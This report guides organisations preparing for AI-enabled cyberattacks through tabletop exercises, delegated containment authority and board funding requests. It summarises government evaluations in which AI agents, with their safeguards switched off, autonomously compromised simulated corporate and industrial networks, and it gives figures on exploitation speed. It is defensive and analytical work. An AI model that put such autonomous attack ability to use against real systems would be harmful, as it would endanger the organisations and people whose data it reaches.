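# Preparing for AI-driven cyber risk: leadership support and tabletop exercises

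## What tabletop exercises are and what leadership support means

A tabletop exercise is a facilitated discussion in which people talk through the decisions they would make in an invented incident, without touching live systems. In cybersecurity, the discussion usually covers the incident response plan, which sets out who does what during an attack. Many organisations wrote these plans before frontier AI (the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time) began to make attacks faster and cheaper. In an AI-enabled attack, people use AI for one or more steps, or AI agents (systems that plan and carry out a series of actions with software tools) act alone. Security teams can revise and rehearse their plans for such attacks only if the organisation's leaders give them money, time and the authority to make certain decisions.

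An invented case shows how the last of these can be missing. At 2 a.m. on a Sunday, an analyst at a mid-sized retailer sees an administrator's account copying customer records out of the sales system. She calls the account's owner, who has not logged in since Friday. She disables the account, but the copying resumes under another one. By 2.15 she knows she needs to take the sales system off the network. That would stop all online orders, and under the company's plan only the chief operating officer, whose phone is on silent, may approve it. The chief information security officer (CISO), the executive who runs the company's security, answers at once and agrees with the analyst, but can't approve the shutdown either. At 5.40 the chief operating officer wakes, reads the messages and approves it within a minute, but the intruder already has the whole customer database.

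Everyone in this story was competent, and it was reasonable to reserve the decision for a senior executive, since a needless shutdown costs money. *Incident Response Recommendations and Considerations for Cybersecurity Risk Management* (Nelson, Rekhi and colleagues, 2025), the current guidance from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), describes leaders who keep the final word on shutting down or rebuilding critical services. But the retailer had no arrangement for when that leader was asleep. An afternoon's exercise would probably have exposed the gap, because somebody would have asked what happens if the executive doesn't answer the phone. To close the gap, the board would also have had to give someone on the night shift the authority to act. That person would then need to practise using it, because a duty manager who has never used a power may not remember having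 it, or may not dare to use it.

### The parts of an exercise

Planning starts with an objective. Brian Donohue, a researcher at the security company Daylight Security, told the journalist Billy Hurley that teams without a clear aim end up "playing infosec Dungeons and Dragons", with no measurable result. An earlier NIST guide, *Guide to Test, Training, and Exercise Programs for IT Plans and Capabilities* (Grance, Nolan and colleagues, 2006), says every tabletop should check the content of the plan, the roles it assigns and how teams depend on one another. Those aims are still too general to score. FEMA's *Homeland Security Exercise and Evaluation Program* (2020), the US emergency management agency's manual for exercises of all kinds, offers more specific targets, each made up of a critical task, a quantity and a time limit. The retailer's target might be to take one sales system offline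 within 20 minutes of a confirmed intrusion, at any hour.

The participants are the people whose roles in the plan are relevant to the exercise's objective. For the retailer, that means the night analyst, the CISO and the chief operating officer, and probably someone from legal and someone from communications. Grance and colleagues advise training people in their roles beforehand and seating them away from their usual teammates so that they think for themselves.

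The next element is the scenario, a description of the invented incident. Designers tend to make it too long. Grance and colleagues prefer a short scenario because participants may be tempted to spend the session picking apart a long, detailed one. The scenario can also start partway through the incident. The trade publication SC Media suggests opening some AI scenarios after a control has already failed, for instance with a fraudulent transfer that has gone through and an audit trail that looks legitimate. The security team then has to respond to an attack it can no longer stop at the outset.

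A facilitator presents the scenario, asks questions and keeps the discussion on topic, while a data collector writes down what people decide. Both need to know the plan well. FEMA asks facilitators to remind participants that the setting is no-fault, which matters a good deal when a junior analyst has to tell the chief operating officer, in front of the group, that he or she is causing the problem.

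An inject is a new piece of information that the facilitator gives participants during the exercise to force a decision and keep the discussion from settling. Grance and colleagues give the example of a message that the vehicle carrying the backup tapes is stuck in traffic and will arrive three hours late. For elaborate exercises, they script each inject in full, with its time, sender, recipient, means of delivery and exact wording. At a small tabletop, the facilitator may just read it out. *Multimodal Analytics of Cybersecurity Crisis Preparation Exercises* (Borchers, Švábenský and colleagues, 2026) describes a browser-based platform that delivers injects automatically and logs every action the teams take in reply. A good inject can be mundane. Betsy Soehren Jones, a consultant who runs exercises for energy companies, told Hurley that hers include a chief information officer stuck in a lift.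 The retailer's inject would be that the chief operating officer's phone goes to voicemail.

Participants must answer each inject with a decision, and many plans turn out to lack the detail this requires. SC Media classes phrases such as "escalate to leadership" as intentions, not decisions. The group has to name the action, the person who orders it, and what gives that person the authority to do so. The exercise is already worthwhile if it reveals that two people would name different decision-makers.

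After the discussion, the facilitator holds a short debrief, called a hotwash. The organisers then write an after-action report, which records what the exercise revealed and gives each fix an owner and a date. FEMA has evaluators compare what people did with what the plan required, then look for the underlying cause of any difference. At the retailer, the visible fault is an unanswered phone, and the underlying cause is that the plan names one person and no deputy.

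The last part, the repeat test, is easy to skip. FEMA wants organisations to track each fix to completion and have a way to confirm that it works. The retailer could do this with little effort by phoning the new deputy at 2 a.m., on a night that only two people know about, and timing how long the deputy takes to answer.

A tabletop exercise requires little equipment. CISA, the US government's cybersecurity agency, publishes templates for the invitation, slides, feedback form and after-action report.

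### Executive, technical and live formats

Executive and technical exercises can use the same scenario but have little else in common. Executives have to decide whether to pay a ransom, when to disclose the attack and whether to shut down part of the business. Howard Foard, who directs exercises at the consultancy Booz Allen, gave Hurley a sample objective for each group. Executives would practise ransom and "materiality" decisions (whether an incident is serious enough that investors must be told), weighing the financial, legal, operational and reputational risks. A technical team would work through its documented procedures and note wherever it had to improvise. According to Grance and colleagues, executive sessions typically last two to four hours and technical ones two to eight. British officials also use a managerial level between the two, and call the three levels gold, silver and bronze.

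Grance and colleagues recommend that senior and operational groups exercise separately at first, because their responsibilities differ, and then together. The joint session deserves more attention than it usually gets. The retailer's analysts could have held a flawless technical exercise that ended with a request for shutdown, and its executives could have held a flawless one that began with them considering that request. Only a combined exercise would have revealed the three and a half hours lost between those two points.

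A live test, by contrast, uses working or copied systems. For example, staff might restore a database from backup, or cut the power to a server and measure how long recovery takes. NIST's guide also describes the functional exercise, which falls between a tabletop and a live test. Staff carry out their duties in real time in a simulated environment, for several hours to several days. Technical teams can also practise on a cyber range, a simulated computer network for testing attackers, defenders or AI models. Borchers and colleagues consider tabletops much less work to run than range exercises, and better suited to less technical roles such as IT management.

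A tabletop exercise cannot establish whether systems work. Someone can say that the company will restore from backups, and the group can accept this and move on, but only a live test can establish that the backups work. A live test would not show whether the chief executive is willing to pay a ransom, so an organisation with serious exposure needs both. Grance and colleagues generally put the discussion first, so that people know their roles before they touch equipment. Whether either kind of exercise improves the response to a real attack is a separate, empirical question.

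### Four checks on leadership support

Grance and colleagues list senior management's support among the key steps in setting up an exercise programme. "Support" is vague, and few executives would admit to withholding it from their security team, so the term is more useful when defined by four things that one can check: the budget, staff time, the authority to interrupt business, and the leaders' own attendance.

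The budget should cover the exercises and, more importantly, the repairs that follow. If a company pays for a facilitator but can't afford a second authentication system, it learns about the weakness without being able to fix it. The threat has also changed since many budgets were set. Regulation Tomorrow's *BoE, FCA and HM Treasury publish joint statement on frontier AI models* (2026) summarises the British financial authorities' position that investment should reflect the emerging threat, including the added exposure from old systems that vendors no longer support. It is therefore useful to ask for both the budget line and the date it was last revised.

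Staff time is harder to see in the accounts. Grance and colleagues estimate that planning a simple tabletop takes at least a month and a large one at least three, and somebody has to write the material, facilitate, take notes and follow up on the fixes afterwards. The UK Government's *Government Cyber Security Policy* tells departments to establish what resources and which key people are available before they choose a format. A rota is good evidence of whether leaders have made staff time available. If nobody will cover for the night shift, the exercise will leave out the people on duty at 2 a.m.

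Authority to interrupt business is the component the retailer lacked. Nelson and colleagues say that an incident response policy should state which roles may disconnect or shut down technology, and that everyone with a duty in an incident should have the authority to carry it out. Jisc's *Incident response and policy*, guidance from the British education sector's technology body, advises organisations to approve common steps, such as disconnecting a computer, in advance because seeking permission case by case is often impractical or too slow. Such a step is a pre-authorised action, which named staff may take during an incident without asking for approval. It usually serves containment, which means stopping an attack from spreading, for example by disconnecting a system or cancelling a credential.

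Executives may reasonably object to letting an analyst shut down systems, since one who misreads an alarm could stop sales on the busiest night of the year and the executive would have to answer for it. A board can delegate only part of that authority. It can let the night shift isolate a single server but reserve decisions about the whole sales system for someone senior, or allow a one-hour shutdown that ends unless an executive renews it. For decisions that executives keep, SC Media proposes a time limit after which authority passes to a named fallback role if the decision-maker has not responded. The person in that role knows beforehand that they would then be responsible for the decision and its remaining risk. If a contractor watches the network at night, the contract should include the same terms. Anyone can check these arrangements by asking the person on duty what they are allowed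 to switch off.

Finally, leadership support means attending the exercise. Leaders who send a deputy will still have to make the decisions themselves when an attack comes, and some of the pressure will reach them personally. Slaughter and May's *Cyber a pressing board level issue* points out that attackers may contact board members directly, as happened at Marks & Spencer, and that directors may have to speak to the media, as at the Co-op. The attendance sheet shows whether leaders took part, provided it records who stayed to the end.

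### Assumptions that AI puts in doubt

Some of the thinking behind older plans was outdated before frontier AI arrived. Nelson and colleagues recall that when NIST published the previous edition of its incident guidance in 2012, incidents were fairly rare and narrow, and organisations usually recovered within a day or two. By 2025, recovery often took weeks or months. AI adds to this strain and affects four assumptions in particular.

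One assumption is that there will be time to investigate. Teams learned to detect, investigate, validate and escalate before deciding on containment. The Hacker News' *AI-Speed Attacks Are Forcing a Rethink of Incident Response* (2026) acknowledges that this sequence is still valuable, but argues that it assumes enough time to build confidence before acting. How much time remains needs to be measured, but the retailer's plan would fail even against a fairly slow intruder.

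Plans also tend to treat incidents one at a time. The same CISO, lawyer and two engineers appear in every playbook, and each playbook works on paper because they have no other incident to handle. The SANS Institute, a security training organisation, asks in its readiness self-check whether an organisation has rehearsed two or more severe incidents in the same week. A tabletop exercise can include simultaneous incidents easily enough. The student teams that Borchers and colleagues studied handled several in about 90 minutes.

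*The implications of Frontier AI models for cyber defence* (2026), from New Zealand's NCSC, reports that frontier models can discover software flaws, which malicious actors can then exploit at greater speed and scale than before. The lawyers Mushahwar and Overton, in *Frontier AI Models and Cybersecurity Readiness*, likewise find that familiar risks are becoming easier to execute and harder to contain within traditional response times. A regional retailer therefore has less reason than it once did to assume that skilled attackers are scarce and have richer targets to pursue, and any plan that ranks threats by how few people could carry them out needs a new ranking.

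Finally, older plans rely on recognising a colleague by voice or face, which synthetic audio and video make unsafe. This complicates the obvious fix for the 2 a.m. case, which is to let the retailer's deputy approve a shutdown by phone. An attacker who can imitate the deputy can then order a shutdown, or call the analyst and tell her to leave everything running. According to SC Media, callbacks and dual approval are still useful, but only if they are truly independent: the employee must dial a number obtained separately from the request, and two approvers who rely on the same compromised channel provide little more protection than one. The separate channel must also keep working during the attack. Foard, who ran a tabletop on AI-assisted attacks in November 2026, warned that the systems people use to coordinate during an incident "may not be there for us", so the deputy's number should also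 be on paper.

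## How fast AI attack ability has grown

The retailer's analyst waited nearly three and a half hours for someone to approve a shutdown. Whether a company can survive such a wait depends on how much an attacker can do in that time, which AI has quickly increased. The most consistent public measurements come from the AI Security Institute (AISI), a British government body that has tracked AI models' hacking ability since 2023. It builds cyber ranges, gives an AI agent a target in them and records how far the agent gets.

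### From half an attack to a whole one

AISI's *Cyber and Autonomous Systems* reports that the institute tested seven models on two cyber ranges in March 2026. One range, The Last Ones, simulates a 32-step attack on a company network, from first reconnaissance to full control. AISI estimates that a human would need 20 hours to complete it. The designers deliberately included a route through the network, and the agent starts with access, so the test doesn't cover breaking in. No model finished, and the best of those AISI had tested before April, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 16 steps.

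A model first completed all 32 steps in April. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* reports that a new Anthropic model did so in three of ten attempts and averaged 22 steps. AISI allowed each attempt 100 million tokens (the fragments of text that a model reads and writes) but did not report the cost. Scores were still rising at that limit, so a higher one would probably have raised them further. The model failed on the second range, Cooling Tower, which simulates an industrial site. It got stuck in the range's ordinary office IT, so the failure is weak evidence about its skill with industrial equipment.

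AISI concluded only that the model could attack small, weakly defended networks once somebody had given it access. The range had no active defenders and few defensive tools. The model could also set off alarms without penalty, whereas a human intruder who trips one has to hurry or leave.

By May these figures were out of date. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that a newer version of Mythos Preview finished The Last Ones in six out of ten attempts and Cooling Tower in three out of ten. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 finished The Last Ones in three out of ten. The newer version of Mythos Preview kept the same name, so a company that watched only for new model names would have missed the improvement.

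AISI also measures progress with a larger set of shorter tasks. It timed human experts on over a third of them, estimated the times for the rest, and worked out the length of task that each model completes 80% of the time. For Claude Sonnet 4.5, released in September 2025, that length was 16 minutes. In November 2025 AISI estimated that this length was doubling every 8 months, which means it grows by a factor of about 2.8 a year. By February 2026 its estimate of the doubling time was 4.7 months, or almost sixfold growth a year.

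Even at the faster rate, going from 16 minutes to eight hours would take about five doublings, or nearly two years. Mythos Preview appeared about six months after Sonnet 4.5 and completed all of AISI's tasks of eight hours or more on every attempt. But there are only six such tasks, and few humans have been timed on them. AISI could not tell whether the jump was a one-off or the start of a steeper trend.

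### Zero Energy

In April, AISI acknowledged that undefended ranges would soon be too easy to be useful for comparing strong models. It spent five months on a harder one, Zero Energy, and published the results on 1 December as *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy, our hardest cyber range to date*. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) describes the design in full. The range simulates a fictional company that does sensitive commercial research. The company separates the corporate, management and research parts of its network, signs or encrypts internal traffic, and runs automated protection on its computers.

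This time, AISI did not build in a route to the target. Diario TI's *GPT-6.2 Astra supera la prueba de ciberataque más difícil del Reino Unido* reports that Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) reviewed the design and found no complete path. With no steps to count, a run succeeded only if the model obtained a reusable credential for the research network's administrator account.

OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra solved the range in all 12 of its runs. GPT-6 Astra succeeded in all 11 runs that it completed, and an infrastructure fault cut short the twelfth. GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model from July, failed every time. The median GPT-6.2 Astra run took 15.4 hours and cost $168, compared with 42.6 hours and $429 for GPT-6 Astra. The fastest GPT-6.2 Astra run took 5 hours 18 minutes and cost about $50. Most criminals could afford these prices. Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest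 cybersecurity test in five hours* reports that AISI had predicted no model released in 2026 would solve the range.

Several features of the test favoured the models. AISI had switched off the safeguards that normally stop them from helping with attacks. Nobody was watching the network or responding to alerts, and a Windows feature that protects stored credentials was off for technical reasons. A misconfigured router also let the models reach protected internal systems from the start, though without any login. AISI acknowledged that the models began "from a position of assumed compromise" (quoted in Mathur, *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation*). It plans to test the next version from both outside and inside the network.

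Other features made the task harder, as the models had no internet connection and no human to guide them. Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities* reports that Peter Haigh, the NCSC's deputy chief technology officer, thinks the simulated network may be more secure than many real ones. AISI calls its findings "a floor, not a ceiling". This fairly describes the models' skill, but the findings don't set a minimum chance of breaking into a real company, because an outsider would first have to gain the foothold that these models received by accident.

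The missing defenders probably matter most. In *Dynamic Cyber Ranges* (2026), AI attackers succeeded 41–100% of the time on undefended networks, but only 0–55% of the time when researchers added AI defenders. In one scenario the defender kept the attacker out of all 15 machines, and in another it tripled the time the attacker needed. Those attackers were weaker than the Astra models, so the effect may not be the same size against those models.

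Some evidence suggests, though, that models have improved less at hiding than at breaking in. *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, a September evaluation by the AI testing company Irregular, gives GPT-6 Astra 100% on finding and exploiting flaws, up from 85% for GPT-5.6 Sol. On evasion, Astra scored 52% and Sol 51%. Irregular also saw no successful attack on a fully hardened target, which seems to conflict with AISI's result. The two results are difficult to compare because "hardened" has no standard definition and AISI's models started inside the network. The retailer's analyst did detect the intruder, and Haigh thinks defenders could detect attacks like these, but that detection helps only if they react in time.

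### Time to exploit

Time to exploit is the time between a flaw's disclosure and its first use in an attack. It measures what attackers do in practice, whereas range tests measure what models can do under laboratory conditions. Sergej Epp, CISO of the security company Sysdig, tracks it on a public dashboard called the Zero Day Clock. According to Resilient Cyber's *The Zero Day Clock Is Ticking*, the dashboard uses 3,515 disclosed flaws, each matched to an exploit. The median time to exploit fell from 771 days in 2018 to 84 days in 2021.

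Tom's Hardware's *Zero Day Clock visualizes and quantifies the effects of AI* instead gives the mean, which fell from nearly a year in 2021 to just over a day in 2026. The two figures for 2021 differ so much because a few flaws that attackers first used years later raise the mean. By August, Gerlach (2026), in *Time to Exploit Went Negative. Your Code Was Never On the Clock*, put the average at minus 23 hours, which means that many attacks came before public disclosure. Some of these attacks used zero-days, flaws that had no fix when someone found or attacked them, so faster patching would not have helped.

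The trend is real, but the Clock probably exaggerates it because it leaves out the many flaws that nobody has attacked. Its recent figures may also be too low if it groups flaws by year of disclosure. Flaws disclosed in 2018 have had eight years to be attacked, but those disclosed in 2026 have had only months, so any that will first be attacked later are not yet counted.

The date of disclosure is uncertain. The research company VulnCheck found that attackers had used almost 30% of exploited flaws on or before the day each received its official catalogue number, up from 24%. But its researcher Patrick Garrity points out in Infosecurity Magazine's *Zero-Day Exploits Surge, Nearly 30% of Flaws Attacked Before Disclosure* that vendors had already announced some of those flaws in public advisories.

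The SANS Institute and the Cloud Security Alliance, an industry group, add a more important caveat in a joint briefing that argues for more security resources. They say damage has not risen in proportion to attack ability, and the available counts support this. VulnCheck recorded 884 newly exploited flaws in 2025, up 15%, which is a modest increase compared with the drop in time to exploit from months to hours.

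British incident figures even fell. The NCSC handled 429 incidents in the year to September 2025 and classed nearly half as nationally significant, according to TechRepublic's *'A Call to Arms' as UK Faces 50% Surge in Major Cyberattacks* (2025). ITPro's *'AI is accelerating a cybersecurity problem many organizations already had'* reports that 337 incidents needed the NCSC's support in the following year and that 80 were nationally significant. The NCSC may have counted differently in the two years, so the drop is weak evidence that attacks did less harm, but it does make a surge in proportion to the Clock hard to believe.

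### The attacks of autumn 2026

That second count ended on 31 August. In November the NCSC reported a marked rise in AI-assisted attacks since September. Attackers had taken programs that companies use to test their own security and paired them with cheap open models, which anyone can download and run, or with model access from illicit resellers. According to UA.News' *UK cyber centre reports sharp rise in AI-driven attacks*, the programs look for systems exposed to the internet and try weak passwords on them. Some attacks led to intrusions and others to outages.

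The NCSC insisted that none of this was new. The attackers mostly exploited weaknesses left by years of postponed maintenance, and AI had made their attacks faster, cheaper and more persistent. CyberScoop's *UK cyber agency, threat companies tracking rise in AI-assisted hacks* (2026) reports the NCSC's judgement that good security practice would have prevented nearly all the attacks it saw.

American agencies reached much the same view from their own cases. MeriTalk's *CISA Warns of Agentic AI-Fueled Cyberattacks Against Federal Agencies* reports that CISA had responded to numerous such incidents by 30 November. CISA found that attackers were using the same tactics and targeting the same flaws as before, but faster and against more targets. Among other things, it told organisations to name the staff authorised to contain an attack.

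On 13 November the FBI issued an advisory about ARTEX, a freely available testing tool that attackers had misused since at least August. IBTimes UK's *FBI Warns Hackers Are Using AI to Automate Attacks* reports the FBI's finding that attackers in some intrusions went from choosing a target to holding privileged access in under three hours. On 5 December the FBI issued a broader warning about campaigns that had run since at least October with limited human involvement. Shuvrajit's *FBI warns AI helping hackers automate attacks on US targets* lists critical infrastructure, government and law enforcement among the targets.

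Japan's figures suggest that the volume of attacks rose too. Nippon.com's *Double Trouble* (2026) reports that the country's privacy regulator received 830 reports of breaches by unauthorised access in the first 16 days of October, against fewer than 200 a month in the spring, a more than sevenfold rise in the daily rate. Many of the breaches are thought to involve AI, but the total doesn't separate those from the rest or measure how serious each breach was. Some of the FBI's larger numbers also need careful reading. Its figure of more than 2,250 customer organisations in one campaign refers to attempted sign-ins, not break-ins.

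### A new danger or faster familiar attacks

In May 2025, ITPro's *AI-enabled cyber attacks exacerbated by digital divide in UK* reported the NCSC's forecast that AI would increase the volume and impact of intrusions up to 2027 by improving existing techniques, without creating new kinds of attack. The NCSC's annual review of November 2026 supports the forecast. According to techUK's *AI didn't create the weaknesses, it's revealed them*, none of the AI use that the centre observed in real attacks had enabled a new class of attack.

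This NCSC finding is the best available evidence about actual attackers, so a company with exposed systems and weak passwords should fix those before it spends anything on exotic defences. However, the NCSC can only study attacks that somebody noticed, and a novel one would be easier to miss.

Those who see a new danger can point to the Astra models, which solved Zero Energy by forming hypotheses, designing experiments and building their own tools, behaviour AISI had not seen on its earlier ranges. They can also point to events outside the laboratory. Boston 25 News' *UK cyber chief says the UK will face AI cyberattacks* describes a rush in late October to update systems after AI helped to find two critical flaws in a programming language that 70% of websites depend on. Good practice can limit the damage from an unknown flaw, but defenders can't patch it until they know about it.

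Much of the disagreement arises because the two sides are describing different models. The autumn attackers often used cheap open models. AISI found in 2026 that leading open models performed about as well on cyber tasks as closed models released four to seven months earlier, down from a gap of six to ten months through most of 2025. The NCSC's finding therefore describes attackers using models roughly as capable as the best ones available in the spring, while Zero Energy shows what the best autumn models can do with their safeguards off. Both accounts can be right about 2026, but the NCSC's may need revising first, since Haigh expects open models to match Astra's cyber ability during 2027.

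Familiar attacks still worry Haigh. He thinks it possible, "perhaps likely", that the newest models could compromise some British companies' networks on their own, given the practices his centre commonly sees. He also wants organisations to fix flaws in internet-facing systems within hours rather than days. Good practice might have stopped nearly every autumn attack, but patching once a month, as many companies reasonably did a few years ago, no longer counts as good practice.

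### How soon plans go out of date

Haigh advises organisations to treat any risk analysis from 2025 or earlier as probably out of date. As of December 2026, that includes some documents less than a year old. According to CursDeGuvernare's *2 modele OpenAI au compromis autonom „Zero Energy*, AISI raised its forecasts repeatedly during the year, and progress still exceeded them. Only seven months separated the first completion of The Last Ones from the GPT-6.2 Astra runs on Zero Energy.

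An annual review is therefore too infrequent for anything that depends on what attackers can do. A review every six months is easier to justify, since that is roughly how long open models take to catch up. A company should also hold a review whenever AISI or the NCSC reports that models have beaten a kind of defence it relies on. These intervals are a matter of judgement, because a sixfold rise in the length of task a model can finish does not imply a sixfold rise in the harm it will cause.

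The lag between closed and open models also gives scenario writers some warning. Today's test results for the best closed models are a fair guide to the abilities ordinary criminals may have in six to nine months. This warning is useful because a large exercise takes months to plan, and the team may not run it again for a year. A scenario for the second half of 2027 could reasonably give a criminal group the ability that GPT-6 Astra showed on Zero Energy.

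Some parts of a scenario go out of date faster than others. In the NCSC's latest review, 88% of incidents at large organisations began with attacks on public-facing applications, phishing, misuse of valid accounts, or attacks on remote access services. Those entry points will probably still be realistic in a year, but the scenario's timings and its assumptions about how much skill or money an attacker needs will be out of date.

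The retailer could therefore keep its 2 a.m. opening but shorten the timeline. The FBI's figure of under three hours covers the whole route to privileged access, and this intruder already has an administrator's account when the analyst first looks at the screen. The security company Elastic found that attackers used stolen credentials an average of eight minutes after the initial infection. Giving the night shift until 5.40 to reach the chief operating officer is too generous. Thirty minutes would be a harder test, and the facilitator should record the date and the evidence for choosing it, so that the next facilitator can tell whether it still holds.

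## Asking the board for money, staff and authority

The retailer's CISO can run a harder exercise, but only the board can pay for more engineers or let the night shift stop online sales. The Cloud Security Alliance's *The "AI Vulnerability Storm"* (April 2026) is a guide to making such requests, written by a large group of security specialists. Three people led the work: Gadi Evron, who runs the security company Knostic; Rich Mogull, the Alliance's chief analyst; and Rob T. Lee, chief of research at the SANS Institute.

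Evron, Mogull and Lee (2026) began writing on a Friday, days after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview and Project Glasswing, which gave selected software makers early access to the model so they could fix their own products. They had 30 pages by Sunday night, as Lee recalls in *The Mythos CISO Briefing*. They wrote for security leaders and board stakeholders, particularly any CISO who needed a believable plan for a meeting on Monday. The SANS Institute (2026) counted more than 60 named contributors, including a former director of CISA and Google's CISO, and more than 250 CISOs who reviewed the text. The 1 May version still labels its risk register and timetable as drafts.

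### From more flaws to underfunded controls

The briefing's first reason for requesting more money is that AI models let people find software flaws, and write programs that exploit them, with less skill and at lower cost. In Anthropic's tests on Firefox, Mythos Preview produced 181 working exploits, compared with two for Claude Opus 4.6 under the same conditions. The briefing predicted that the software makers in Glasswing would find flaws at a similar pace and send their customers large numbers of patches.

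Each patch also helps attackers, who can compare the software before and after it to find the flaw, and AI speeds up the comparison. The customer has to find every copy of the software, test the patch and install it, often within hours if the Zero Day Clock is a fair guide. Morey Haber of the security company BeyondTrust, quoted in Security Boulevard's *U.S. Officials Consider Three-Day Patch Rule in Wake of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026), describes patching in a large organisation as a chain of dependencies and warns that a patch may not be available in time. Kumari, in *AI makes finding open source flaws easier*, cites research in which serious flaws in applications took almost 55 days on average to fix.

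A company can't deal with flaws faster than its remediation capacity allows, which is the number its staff can check, fix and test in a given time. The same staff also have to review more new code, because AI helps their colleagues write it faster.

The board may not notice the strain. Suppose the retailer's risk report assumes that attackers need a month to exploit a newly disclosed flaw. The report then marks an average patching time of three weeks as green, and directors have no reason to pay for faster patching, even though it might stop the next attack.

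The Cloud Security Alliance briefing rates this outdated risk model as one of five critical risks in its register of 13. The other four are faster exploitation, too little use of AI by defenders, poorly controlled AI agents inside the company, and detection and response at human speed. The last of these includes delays in authorising containment, which is how the retailer lost its customer database. Lee admits that the team listed outdated risk models as a danger before noticing that it had told nobody to update them, so it added that action late.

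Seven months of results from Glasswing support the point about discovery. VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) counts 37,966 findings in Anthropic's public record, 217 of them labelled "fixed". Since September, the record had gained nearly 12,000 findings and 15 fixes. The volunteers and small teams who maintain open-source software had to do much of the checking. The maintainers of curl, a widely used tool for transferring data, decided that 19 of 34 published reports did not describe vulnerabilities.

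Cornelißen (2026) points out in *Glasswing* that the count by VulnCheck, which sells information about vulnerabilities, covers only open-source projects, so it omits whatever Microsoft or Cisco repaired in its own products. The figures therefore can't show whether companies received the flood of patches that the briefing predicted. VulnCheck also knew of real attacks on only two of the 442 catalogued flaws that Anthropic is credited with finding, either because most of the flaws mattered little or because defenders reached them first. The practical lesson for a board is that an AI scanner mostly produces a longer list of possible flaws unless engineers check its findings.

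### Ten questions, and two that produce numbers

A CISO needs to know where the organisation is slow before asking the board for anything. The Cloud Security Alliance briefing offers ten questions to help find out. Several concern AI and software, such as whether employees may use coding agents and whether anything checks code changes before they go live. Others concern influence, such as whether the security team can make changes itself or only recommend them, and whether it knows how to get key suppliers to do urgent work.

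The most useful question is how long the company's fastest security-driven change to a live system took in the past year, answered with a real example rather than a policy statement. At the retailer, the answert might be nine days. The change records show that an engineer wrote the fix in four hours and tested it in a day, then waited more than a week for the online sales manager's approval and a release slot. Another engineer would have saved a few hours, while a standing approval for urgent fixes would have saved the week. The CISO can use the answer to decide whether to ask for money or authority. Because the fastest change may be unusual, the CISO should also report the median time for the last ten such changes.

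The CISO could also check whether executives agree on what counts as urgent, because "if everything is a crisis, nothing is urgent". This could be tested in half an hour by giving each executive, separately, the same six invented alerts and asking which ones justify a phone call at 2 a.m. and which justify stopping sales. If the chief operating officer and the finance director agree on only two of the six, the night analyst can't be expected to guess which response they want.

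In *Draft review comments*, cablepull, an outside reader, objects that the list assumes an organisation can act once it knows the answers, although many firms leave their security to contractors. Such a firm also has to ask whether its contracts allow emergency changes and who is authorised to order one at night.

### Burnout as an operational risk

The briefing classes exhaustion among security staff as a direct operational risk, because a company can't quickly replace expertise that takes years to acquire. Boards often treat such exhaustion as a personnel matter.

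Suppose the retailer has three engineers who can each deal with 15 flaws a week, and 40 arrive. The team can keep up, with room for five more. If one engineer resigns, capacity drops to 30 and the backlog grows by ten a week. Hiring a replacement might take roughly 13 weeks, by which time 130 flaws are waiting. After a quarter of falling behind, one of the two remaining engineers may well resign too. A fourth engineer would have looked idle for part of most weeks, but the team could still have handled 45 flaws a week after the first resignation, so no backlog would have built up.

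The Cloud Security Alliance briefing advises requesting extra headcount and a budget for reserve capacity. It warns, "We cannot outwork machine-speed threats." It also recommends treating mental health support and staff retention as urgently as the technical work.

Surveys suggest that many teams have little spare capacity. In a survey of 1,800 people by ISACA, a professional body, about 68% found their jobs more stressful than five years ago, according to Information Age's *AI attacks driving cybersecurity workers to the brink*. The share who said colleagues were leaving because of stress rose from 47% to 52% in a year. Among the survey's European respondents, 56% said their teams were understaffed, according to ITPro's *Rising threats and under-resourcing for cybersecurity is taking a toll*. *Life and Times of The Cybersecurity Professional VIII* (2026), from ISSA, another professional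 association, links the skills shortage to diverted staff and reports that 44% of teams were redirected to incident response.

The respondents work in the field and would benefit from larger budgets, and none of these figures isolates the effect of AI. A board should give more weight to the company's own records of resignations, cancelled leave and night call-outs.

The briefing recommends that every security team adopt AI agents, which could make matters worse at first because staff who are already behind must find time to learn them. It acknowledges this problem, describing people under pressure to bring AI into their work, often without management taking anything else away. A request for AI tools should therefore specify what work will stop while the team learns to use them.

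### What the briefing asks for in 90 days

The briefing's request to the board has six parts:

- more people, whether reassigned staff, new employees or contractors;
- AI tools for all security functions, including review of the company's own code;
- hardening, which includes dividing the network so that an intruder can't move freely, blocking unexpected outgoing connections, and using logins that resist phishing;
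- faster purchasing and approval of new defences;
- updated response playbooks, with pre-authorised actions and plans for simultaneous incidents;
- regular progress reports.

It also suggests that the CISO present these requests by telling directors that the security they have already funded makes the company's AI plans possible. Lee considers this the strongest line in the document because it turns a request for security money into a discussion of something the board already wants. Directors should still ask which AI project would stop without the new spending.

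Behind the request is a longer timetable of 11 actions, which the Cloud Security Alliance briefing sets out as follows.

| Action | Start | Time to finish |
|---|---|---|
| Have AI agents review the company's own code | This week | Ongoing |
| Require security staff to use AI agents | This week | Ongoing |
| Prepare for continuous patching | This week | 45 days |
| Update risk models and reports | This week | 45 days |
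| Set up a group to speed approval of new defences | This week | 6 months |
| Put controls on the company's own AI agents | This month | 45 days |
| List all systems and remove unneeded ones | This month | 90 days |
| Harden systems and networks | This month | 6 months |
| Plant decoys that reveal intruders | Within 90 days | 6 months |
| Automate parts of incident response | Within 90 days | 12 months |
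| Build a permanent team to find and fix flaws | Within 6 months | 12 months |

The paper calls this timetable aggressive and concedes that it "may prove unrealistic for all organizations", because some have complicated systems and others have no budget. The timetable also fits poorly with the paper's advice that long-term goals be at most a quarter away, since five of the actions take six months or more. A board that approves a 90-day plan should expect hardening to be under way but not complete on day 90.

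The order of the steps is also open to question. The briefing requires staff to start using AI agents this week, but the work of protecting those agents starts later in the month, even though the briefing calls them insecure by default. It does ask for mandatory controls from the outset, and for limits on what an agent can do to be set before it gets access to live systems. A cautious company could begin with agents that can read a copy of its code but can't change anything.

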